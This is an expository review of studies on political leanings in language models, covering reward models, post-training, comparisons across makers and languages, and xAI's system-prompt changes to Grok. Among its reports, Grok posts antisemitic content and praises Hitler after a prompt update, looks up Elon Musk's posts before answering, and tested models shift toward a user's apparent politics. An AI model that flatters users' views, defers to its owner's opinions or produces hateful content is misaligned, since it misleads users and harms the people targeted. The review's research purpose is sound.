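Reward models can also have a political tilt. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had three public reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, after removing the little political content they found in the training data. These models still scored the left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases, although they scored the right-leaning ones higher on taxation. The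 researchers could not find the cause. Differences in style explained the tilt in at most one of the four datasets. Another language model had written the political statements, which may have affected the scores. Still, a developer who asks raters to judge only accuracy could apparently end up with a political tilt that no rater chose.

The comparisons may also contain hardly any politics. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in two widely used public sets of comparisons differed mostly in length, tone and style. In terms of the worked example, r_A − r_B was close to zero, and training on these sets barely changed the stances the models had picked up from the example answers.

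They then built a set of comparisons in which the preferred answer always took one side and the rejected answer the other. PPO, the method closest to the worked example, still left the models' stances on immigration almost unchanged. Lowering β allowed more movement, as the formula predicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model, moved the stances much further, especially in a direction the model already favoured. But with DPO, a larger β went with larger shifts, the opposite of what the formula suggests. Knowing a company's β would therefore not be enough to predict its model's leanings.

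Liu and colleagues come closest to testing the example experimentally. They took 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and reworded some of them many times for training. They then trained three base models on mixtures in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. When tested on questions the training had covered, the models favored the majority side more heavily than the mixture did. The same happened in parallel experiments on education and religion.

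This kind of exaggeration does happen, but the formula can explain only part of it. Training models to imitate example answers produced a strong effect, even though imitation involves no reward model and no β. Training sequences that ended with GRPO, which does optimise a reward, exaggerated least. Most of the exaggeration went away when the models reasoned before answering, although they still favoured the larger group's answers.

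The order of training also affected how easily a developer could undo a tilt. A second round of imitation on a roughly balanced mixture brought models with a strong party leaning back to the middle. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and correcting a strong tilt with DPO took a clear majority of opposing answers. A team that inherits a tilted model and uses DPO to train it on equal numbers of left and right answers may therefore change very little.

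### Principles and system prompts

When a developer has a model judge answers by written principles, policy or model behaviour staff draft the principles, and company leaders can approve or change them. If the company publishes them as a constitution or model specification, they become the most visible of its choices. Readers still can't see how often the training used a given sentence, or what other guidelines staff followed.

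Written principles also leave much to the judge's discretion. Even one that sounds even-handed, such as "Present both sides of contested questions", requires the judge to decide whether the cause of climate change, the fairness of an election or the legality of a war is contested. If the judge is a model, its decision will reflect what it learned from its own text, examples and raters.

The people who run the product control the system prompt and can change it at any time, as xAI has done with its chatbot Grok. Some companies publish their prompts. Otherwise, users have to rely on the company's description or try to extract the text from the model. The prompt's effect comes on top of any leaning the model acquired in training.

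### Does the leaning come from the text or from post-training?

Researchers long attributed models' political leanings mostly to the text used in pretraining. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, traced the leanings to that text's slant. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared how models and different groups of Americans answered opinion surveys. Some later researchers cite that paper as evidence that models reflect the people who are over-represented on the web. But Fulay and colleagues cite it for the finding that base models leaned somewhat to the right and moved left after fine-tuning, which points to post-training as a cause.

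*The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes the leftward lean of current models to their training text, partly because models from different developers lean so similarly. That inference is reasonable, since the public text collections are so alike. But developers also do post-training in similar ways. If they hire similar raters and reuse the same model-written examples, that would also make their models lean alike.

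A direct test is to compare models before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent did this for attitudes to countries in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026). They chose seven model families, each from a different company: Mistral from France; Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma from the United States; and Alibaba's Qwen, Baichuan, 01.AI's Yi and Zhipu's GLM from China. Each company had released both a base model and a post-trained chat model of the same size.

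Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, with the names left blank. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the airspace of the second, which shoots it down and kills the crew. The first country claims a navigation error, and the second says the incursion was deliberate. They filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries and presented the scenarios to models in English, French and Chinese. They asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries, since some models tend to pick whichever option comes first or second.

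Each model's preference was measured from the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next word, rather than from the text it wrote. The preference is expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to one. The main analysis uses 31 of the 79 scenarios, in which asking which country was more justified and asking which was less justified usually produced opposite preferences. A model that picks the same country both times is probably reacting to the wording or the position of the answer.

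The clearest result came from Qwen 2.5, with questions in English. Its base model scored −0.15 log-odds on favouring China, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and its chat model scored +2.91. The probability of favouring China over the other country rose from about 46% to about 95%. The odds rose about 21-fold, a change of 3.06 log-odds. Bladon and Bent report an 18-fold shift, but that figure is the chat model's odds of 18 to one, not the change from the base model.

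GLM moved towards China by 1.36 and Baichuan by 0.42, while all three Western families moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven families therefore shifted in what Bladon and Bent count as their maker's direction. The exception was Yi, which moved away from China by 0.25. But Qwen was the only Chinese model to finish clearly in China's favour. Baichuan finished at +0.17, GLM at −0.10 and Yi at −0.72.

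Qwen's preference persisted across different wordings of the question and was no stronger for politically sensitive scenarios than for routine ones. It also extended to invented countries, where Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least. Instructing the model in the system prompt to answer as neutrally as possible cut the preference by only 56% on one question and 36% on the other. This suggests that a developer can't always use a system prompt to correct a preference that came from training.

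### How much the seven families prove

The general claim about makers rests on seven observations, one for each family. If each family had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight (the paper's sign test, p = 0.125). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Bladon and Bent themselves found that the sizes of the shifts vary with the method of asking.

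"Maker's direction" is also a generous description for the Western models, because it means only a shift against China. Mistral's chat model, questioned in English, disfavoured France, with a score of −1.46. The three Western models were harder on China when its opponent was Indonesia, Canada or Australia than when its opponent was the United States, which isn't what one would expect if Meta and Google had passed on a preference for their own country. The results fit a shared Western wariness of China better than national loyalty, though they might have some other cause.

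The results for two model families, Mistral and GLM, are hard to interpret. In English, Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.0004, and its chat model 0.09, so the measured preference reflects a small share of the responses the models might have given. In French, the chat model's score for France rose to +0.45. This could mean that the model favors its developer's country more in French, but the two scores are hard to compare because the combined probability of "A" and "B" also rose about sixfold. GLM's supposed base model behaved so differently from the other six that Bladon and Bent suspect it may already have had some post-training. They exclude it from their claim that base models are close to neutral but keep it in the count of six out of seven.

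Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China. But the base models also tended to move that way, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). A language model produced the French and Chinese translations and may have introduced quirks.

The models were small by present standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and larger commercial models may behave differently. The scenarios did not cover Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese companies have the strongest reasons to control the answers, so the test could have missed the largest effects.

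Users might also notice less of a leaning than the scores suggest. When Bladon and Bent let the models explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen mostly picked whichever country was option B. Its choices for and against China nearly cancelled out, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China (+0.84).

There is good evidence that Alibaba's post-training either created a preference for China in Qwen or brought out one that the base model hadn't shown. The study can't show which part of post-training was responsible, or whether anyone at Alibaba wanted the result. It also doesn't show that the cause was "the humans", as its title says, because post-training uses data too, much of it written by other models.

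### Left and right at home

Post-training also seems to add to the tilt on domestic questions, though a view on taxes may not arise in the same way as a preference between countries. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that those trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than those that weren't, although the measurements were often unstable. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* reports a similar gap but warns that it may be partly an illusion, because base models often ramble or ignore the question, and random answers pull a score towards zero. A base model with a definite leaning could therefore look neutral until post-training teaches it to answer properly. The same problem may affect the base models in Bladon and Bent's study, though it is less of a concern for Qwen's, which put nearly all its probability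 on "A" or "B".

Ceron and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of pre-training and post-training on left-right questions. They tested OLMo 3, which made this possible because its developer publishes the training data and several intermediate versions of the model. They gave each version 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, wording each statement 72 ways and repeating each wording 30 times. The base model leaned the same way as the later versions, though less consistently, in favour of welfare, environmental protection and liberal social policy, so post-training did not create the direction of the lean in this model family.

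Post-training may well have strengthened the model's political lean. Only about 2.5% of the post-training documents were political, roughly half the share in pretraining, but they were much more lopsided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to one among the example answers and by 4.5 to one in the comparison data. The model's stances had a correlation of 0.91 with those in the last pretraining collection and 0.96 with those in the example answers.

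These correlations aren't enough to separate the two causes. They rest on eight policy issues, and every collection tilted the same way on all eight, so a model that learned its politics from any one collection would correlate with the others too. OLMo 3 is also only one model family. On present evidence, the shared leftward lean on domestic policy seems to come from the text, and post-training seems able to strengthen it, weaken it or, as Liu and colleagues showed with their mixtures, reverse it. Qwen's preference for China seems more likely to have entered during post-training, or at least to have become visible only then.

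A cleaner experiment would pretrain two base models on text with opposite political slants, post-train one copy of each toward the left and another toward the right, and compare the four resulting models. Christian and colleagues did part of this when they trained different base models on identical comparisons and found that both the base model and the number of comparisons affected the results. But they measured preferences between freedom and love, not political leaning. A large developer could run the full experiment on its own models. Outsiders would have to pay for the pretraining themselves or find a developer willing to release two deliberately slanted models.

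## Do models resemble the companies and countries that made them?

Few outsiders can afford to train several versions of one model with different politics, so researchers have mostly compared finished models from different makers. The best-known comparison, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers collected the models' answers in November and December 2024, and newer versions have since replaced models such as GPT-4o and Grok 1.5.

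### Asking for a description instead of an opinion

Most earlier tests gave models political questionnaires. Buyl and colleagues thought this a poor guide to ordinary use, because people seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a survey and a small change of wording can reverse its answers. They instead gave a model a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" (the contractor who leaked secret American surveillance files in 2013). In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, presented it as the work of an unnamed person, and asked what that person probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of him as neutral.

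A rating therefore depends on both how favorably a model writes and how favorable it judges its own writing to be. Two models could write identical paragraphs about Snowden and still get different scores. The researchers considered using one model to judge all the descriptions, but feared that its politics would distort the results. That concern is reasonable, but a single judge would at least have applied the same standard to every model, which matters in a study of differences between models.

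They repeated this for 3,991 people from Pantheon, a Wikipedia-based database of famous people. All were born after 1850 and lived past 1920. More than half were politicians or soldiers, but the list also includes philosophers, comedians and the footballer Romelu Lukaku. Each model answered in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). After the researchers removed refusals, mix-ups and other unusable answers, 257,417 ratings remained.

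To interpret these ratings politically, the researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and decide which of 61 tags applied. They adapted the tags from the Manifesto Project, a scheme political scientists use to code party programmes. Some tags come in opposing versions, such as support for the European Union and opposition to it. Snowden's tags included support for freedom and human rights and criticism of the United States. A model's average rating of everyone with a given tag shows how warmly it describes people who hold that position.

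The 61 averages for each combination of model and language define a point in a space with 61 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the line along which these points spread out most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. The first line accounted for 54.7% of the variation and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounted for 11.3% and ran from criticism of China to support for free markets and a world with several centres of power. Together they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation, but these percentages don't measure how far apart the models were.

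### Differences by language, region and company

The results depended a good deal on the language of the question. They were similar in English, French and Spanish, with relatively warm descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. In Russian, descriptions were warmer for people who favoured Russia or nationalisation. In Chinese, they were warmer for China's supporters and much cooler for its critics. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in Nature, also found that commercial models' answers were more positive about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports similar patterns across 37 countries.

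The models from Arab countries, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, differed most from those of other regions and lay at the conservative-nationalist end of the main line. Western models rated advocates of equality and human rights more favourably than the others did, while Russian models were comparatively favourable to people tagged as Marxists or defenders of traditional morality. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese companies' models, questioned in Chinese, with American companies' models, questioned in English. The people the American models rated more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

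Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was the most progressive of the American models, and xAI's Grok was comparatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than its rivals to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to central planning.

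### Whose ideology?

To show that a model reflects its creators' ideology, researchers would have to measure the ideology of both, but Buyl and colleagues measured only the models'. Tijl De Bie, a researcher on the study, told Dolan that the models match what people commonly perceive as their creators' views (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026). That's a much looser standard, because almost any result could match somebody's perception of a company. De Bie also said the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models.

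The results fit the title if "creators" means countries, but language is a serious complication. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, while Claude supports all six languages, so the average for Russian models gives more weight to answers in Russian than the Western average does. Comparing Chinese models' answers in Chinese with American models' answers in English changes both the maker and the language. All 19 models supported English, so comparing regions on the English answers alone would have removed most of this problem. The Arab result also comes from only two models, both small compared with Gemini's main rivals.

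If "creators" means founders, the paper's title fits the results poorly. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had just campaigned for Donald Trump when the researchers ran their tests. If models followed their founders' politics, Grok would be on one side and the other Californian companies' models on the other, rather than OpenAI and Anthropic being grouped with xAI, and Meta with Google.

This grouping may be partly an effect of the method, which compared each company's models with the rest of the American group. In an invented example, Gemini scores 0.70 for warmth towards advocates of equality, Llama 0.66, GPT-4o and Claude 0.61 each, and Grok 0.55. GPT-4o is slightly closer to Llama than to Grok, but it falls below the other four models' average of 0.63, as Grok falls below the average of its own comparison group. One or two strongly progressive models can therefore make all the others look conservative.

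Another possible explanation is that companies build models to suit their customers. Buyl and colleagues think Baidu aimed its model at the Chinese market, whereas Alibaba wanted Qwen to beat Western models on international leaderboards. A company could pursue either aim without anyone there sharing its model's politics. The clearest case of a stated purpose is Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values. Its results in French and Spanish were far toward the progressive end. However, Teuken also answered "very negative" unusually often, which makes its position harder to interpret.

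The study can't distinguish between these explanations, since the researchers didn't try to identify causes. The journal version is somewhat more careful about this than the preprint with the same title (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). It describes the effects of language and region as hard to separate, and it refers to how positively a model portrays someone, where the preprint used the term "moral assessments". Both versions have the same number of models, the same number of people and the same two main dimensions.

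The journal version also says that nobody systematically checked GPT-4's tags. The preprint said that tagging errors would reduce the statistical significance of the findings, but the journal version says they won't. The preprint seems closer to the truth about random errors, because putting people in the wrong groups tends to make the groups look more alike. Consistent errors could do more harm. For example, if GPT-4 gave the "peace" tag more readily to Western politicians than to others, a model that merely described Westerners kindly would appear to favour peace.

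### Models from different makers also agree

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether models resemble their creators by placing Chinese and Western models on one political map. He used 75 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler drew the map from the answers of 184 members of the National Council, the larger house of parliament, and then put the questions in German, with arguments for and against, to models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel.

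All 66 models in the analysis fell in one narrow cluster to the left of parliament's centre. The country of origin made no detectable difference (p = 0.872), nor did it matter whether a model was open or closed. Models from 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3% on average) than politicians of the same party did (88.6%). The cluster doesn't seem to be drifting, since in 12 pairs of older and newer models, six moved one way and six the other.

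This is good evidence that models from competing companies give much the same answers on Swiss domestic policy, but it is weaker evidence against Buyl and colleagues' findings. The study included no Russian or Arab models, and a Chinese company has little reason to want a particular answer about the Swiss minimum wage. A Chinese model could agree with its American rivals on all such questions and still describe Hong Kong's opposition quite differently.

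Barmettler also argues that the agreement between Chinese and Western models is evidence against pretraining text as its source. But the models could also agree because they were trained on text with much the same slant, like the text in the collections Ceron and colleagues examined.

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar cluster when models voted on real parliamentary motions. They took 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, removed the introductions and supporting arguments, and told the models to vote for or against each one. Most of the models were small and rather old, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers then used the parties' votes to learn how voting records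 relate to the positions political scientists had given those parties, and used that relationship to place the models on the same scales.

In all three countries the models voted most often with left-wing parties and least often with the radical right. Two models built for particular languages, NorskGPT and the Spanish Aguila, did the same. But the models' positions on the scales were more moderate than their voting agreement suggests. In the Netherlands they were centre-left on economics and closer to the Christian Democrats than to the Greens on social questions.

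Voting agreement can mislead, because a model that supported almost every motion would look close to any party that did the same. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by keeping each motion the same and adding the name of a party as its sponsor. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less likely to support a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party. A general habit of voting "for" can't explain this difference, because the text of the motion hadn't changed.

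### The same model, left-wing and centrist

Barmettler gave a second test to nine leading models, and eight answered often enough for him to use their results. The models read short official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and voted yes or no. He compared their votes with the recommendations of six parties.

DeepSeek's V3.2 shows how much the choice of test can matter. The Smartvote questionnaire placed it in the same left-of-centre cluster as the other models, but its votes on the referenda matched the recommendation of Die Mitte, a centrist party, 88.4% of the time.

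The other models moved in the same direction. On the questionnaire, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats more than with Die Mitte, by four percentage points on average. On the referenda, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. The correlation between how far right a party stands and how much a model agreed with it rose for all eight, from an average of −0.77 on the questionnaire to +0.34 on the referenda. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, all eight would have moved in the same direction, up or down, about once in 128 times.

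Barmettler suspects that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face a specific bill. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a cautious voter ends up closer to the centre. In an extreme case, a program might vote no on all 48 proposals without reading them. If a left-wing party recommended no on 16 and a centrist party on 28, the program would agree with the left-wing party 33% of the time and with the centrist party 58% of the time, so it would look centrist despite having no political views.

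Questioned in German, Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals, and it rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. Mistral voted yes on eight. But the table shows that the other six models voted yes about half the time or more, so a habit of saying no can't explain why they moved.

| Model | Yes votes in German | Yes votes in Italian | Yes votes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
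|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 51% | 46% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 10% | 13% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 56% | 58% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

Another possible explanation is that the models memorized the referendum results, which would make them look centrist if centrist parties win most referenda. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48 referenda, and newspapers had reported most of those results before companies trained these models. With a record that close to the actual results, its agreement with a party could differ by only about two percentage points from how often that party was on the winning side. Memorizing the results would therefore nearly determine which party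 the model agrees with, although Barmettler holds that it would not.

He checked whether models matched the majority less often on referenda held after their release, and found no significant drop. But the comparison included very few later referenda. Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched 80% of earlier results and 75% of eight later ones, while Llama matched 75% of earlier results and 62.5% of later ones. Future referenda would make a better test, because no model could have been trained on the results.

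This conflicts with the findings of Chen and colleagues, whose models stayed on the left even when voting on real motions. One reason may be that a motion asking the government to do something, especially when shown without its introduction, reads more like a questionnaire item than a law with a budget does. The Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish votes are also less famous than national referenda, so models are less likely to have memorized them. The two studies also tested entirely different models, which may explain the difference.

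### Why the tests disagree

A forced choice hides how certain a model is, because a model that gives "for" a probability of 51% casts the same vote as one that gives it 99%. Chen and colleagues looked at these probabilities and found that OpenAI's models were nearly always close to certain, while Llama 2 was often much less certain. Some votes that seem to reveal a leaning are therefore close to coin tosses. An open description lets a model qualify its answer, but a person or program then has to turn the description into a number.

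Refusals distort results in a different way, because researchers usually drop them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 84% of the Smartvote questions and 98% of the short German referendum texts, so Google's leading model is missing from both of Barmettler's main comparisons. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, an earlier Gemini differed most from its American rivals. A refusal can also be political. Asked to rate Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, Sberbank's GigaChat replied in Russian that it disliked changing the subject but would do so now. The researchers had to class this as an unusable answer, although it was more informative than a "neutral" rating would have been.

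The criticism of questionnaires comes mainly from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues. It showed that a model's result on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, can change when the researcher changes the prompt. Buyl and colleagues built their method on three of that paper's recommendations: ask what users would ask, check that the wording doesn't determine the result, and make sure the model really answers. They point out that the first and last conflict, since users rarely demand a one-word verdict, and they used two conversations to avoid this problem.

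Wording matters much more for some models than for others. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, most of them international, and phrased each question in three ways. Rephrasing reversed the small Mistral model's position on 11 issues. When the researchers tried other approaches, such as adding an argument for the opposite side, Mistral changed its position on 19 issues under at least one of them, while Grok-3-mini did so on only five.

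A model's answers can also shift with the user's apparent politics. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) had 21 models judge opposing statements about Brazilian politics, either with no information about the user or with signs that the user was on the left or right. All 21 models moved towards the user's side, according to La Banca (2026) in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*. A test that gives no information about the user therefore measures a model's starting position, and its answers in many real conversations will differ.

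Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%. If that holds more widely, researchers can rank models fairly reliably with a single questionnaire, even though it can't show how the models would handle a real bill. The bias tests that companies run on their own models have the same limits.

### Disputes between countries

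The maker's country does seem to matter on questions about China. Alali and colleagues asked nine models directly about China's treatment of minorities, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and the building of artificial islands. DeepSeek took Beijing's side on all five, Mistral on Tibet and the islands, Gemini on Tibet alone, and the other six on none. These direct questions were in English for every model, so language can't explain the differences. Alali and colleagues write that DeepSeek always kept these positions when asked in other ways, but their counts show that its answer on Xinjiang changed under two of those approaches.

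DeepSeek is only one company, but Bladon and Bent found a similar preference for China in Qwen, also using questions in English. Other Chinese models in their study showed little or no such preference, so being made by a Chinese company makes the preference more likely but does not guarantee it. Chinese companies also work under censorship rules, so a model's answers may not reflect its engineers' opinions.

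There is much less evidence that models take their makers' side in general. All nine models that Alali and colleagues tested, including those from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed that American foreign policy is imperialist. All nine, including DeepSeek, also agreed that Ukraine was justified in its war with Russia. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, Russian models described supporters of Russia relatively positively on average, but many of the answers in that average were in Russian.

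The language of a question can influence a model's answer more than the model's developer does. When Alali and colleagues asked about disputes between countries with different languages, the models reversed their position in 36.7% of cases depending on the language of the question. GPT-4o mini supported Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish, which OpenAI's politics alone cannot explain.

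### Left and right within a country

On taxes, welfare and other domestic questions, models from different makers resemble one another more than they resemble any particular maker. Their shared lean to the left is strongest on questionnaires and varies by subject. The models Barmettler tested were significantly left of the Swiss parliament in nine of 13 policy areas, but not on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media.

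Companies' models differ within this range, as Gemini and Grok did in 2024. But outsiders can't yet tell whether those differences come from the companies' politics, their choice of customers, or training decisions that nobody thought of as political. To find out, researchers would need to know what a company had tried to make its model do and check whether the model's answers matched that aim.

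## How far can a company choose its model's politics?

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, offers the best public evidence on whether a company can deliberately pass its politics on to a model. Musk complains publicly about particular answers, and xAI has published some of the instructions it wrote afterwards, so outsiders can compare what he asked for with what the model did. His stated aim is neutrality, and he calls Grok politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, but he and his fans have often found its answers too "woke".

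### Complaints and instructions

Grok also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, X users discovered that somebody had manipulated its answers about who spreads misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk, as PolitiFact recounts. On 14 May somebody at xAI changed the X bot's system prompt, and Grok began to bring up, unasked, the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI soon removed the instruction. It said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, but it did not say who was responsible.

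If xAI's account is accurate, one employee wanted Grok to talk about South Africa and the company did not. This was still a deliberate transfer of politics, and it took only one person with access to the prompt. xAI then began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the first ones instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical".

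The link between a complaint and a changed answer is clearest in a dispute about political violence. In June 2025 Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under its May prompt, but under the July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

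xAI also instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. Soon afterwards Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Another answer moved straight to one of Musk's own themes. Asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok had named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

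### The antisemitic posts

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated software that supplies instructions to the Grok bot on X. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, and in that time Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that blamed the update for accidentally bringing back old instructions.

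xAI's engineers then tried removing parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. Simon Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, reproduced their findings on his blog. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, these instructions led Grok to join in.

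Someone at xAI wanted a chatbot that offends the politically correct and wrote that into its instructions, so Grok's tone was deliberate, at least when xAI first used the line. But probably no one there intended Grok to praise Hitler, and the praise hurt the company.

Removing lines from the prompt and watching how Grok's behaviour changes is the right kind of test, but only xAI could run it. Willison pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. He had first blamed a published line about politically incorrect claims, and later added a correction. He also passed on an objection from Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, because a small change of wording could not push other companies' models into racism. Bicking offered no experimental evidence. If he is right, xAI's earlier training had left Grok unusually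 easy to push into racism.

### Looking up the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. A caption appeared that read "Considering Elon Musk's views". Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*. Willison got the same kind of search at his first attempt. The news agency AFP confirmed the habit with a question about colonising Mars, in *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025).

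Willison doubted that anyone had told Grok to look up Musk's views, and saw "a good chance this behavior is unintended" (*New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*). xAI similarly said that when users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company. In mid-July xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

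Nobody outside xAI can check this account. If it is right, Grok took opinions from its owner, Elon Musk, more directly than any known prompt had instructed it to. This would require only a search tool and information about who made the model, and other companies' models often have both. The searches don't prove that Musk's posts changed the answer, because Howard could not run the same question without searching.

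### How far the answers moved

The New York Times tested Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Its reporters asked the model 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API that developers use to build Grok into their own products. This comes close to showing the tilt appear when an instruction is added and disappear when it is removed.

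By 11 July, when xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Probably nobody at xAI wanted the shift to the left. Some answers on social issues did move to the right. On 8 July Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but three days later it called the idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two.

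xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these editorial instructions. On the same 41 questions its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The rightward tilt therefore came largely from the prompts, and xAI could add it in an afternoon. It had much less control over which answers would move and in which direction.

The instructions were also in tension with each other. A third-party copy of the Grok 4 prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), allows politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supports them. It also allows Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a "non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Musk's complaints, by contrast, were about answers he thought were too left-wing.

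### Grok in 2026

A year later, Grok still did not answer as its owner might have wanted. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions designed by researchers and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table gives the results from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

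| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

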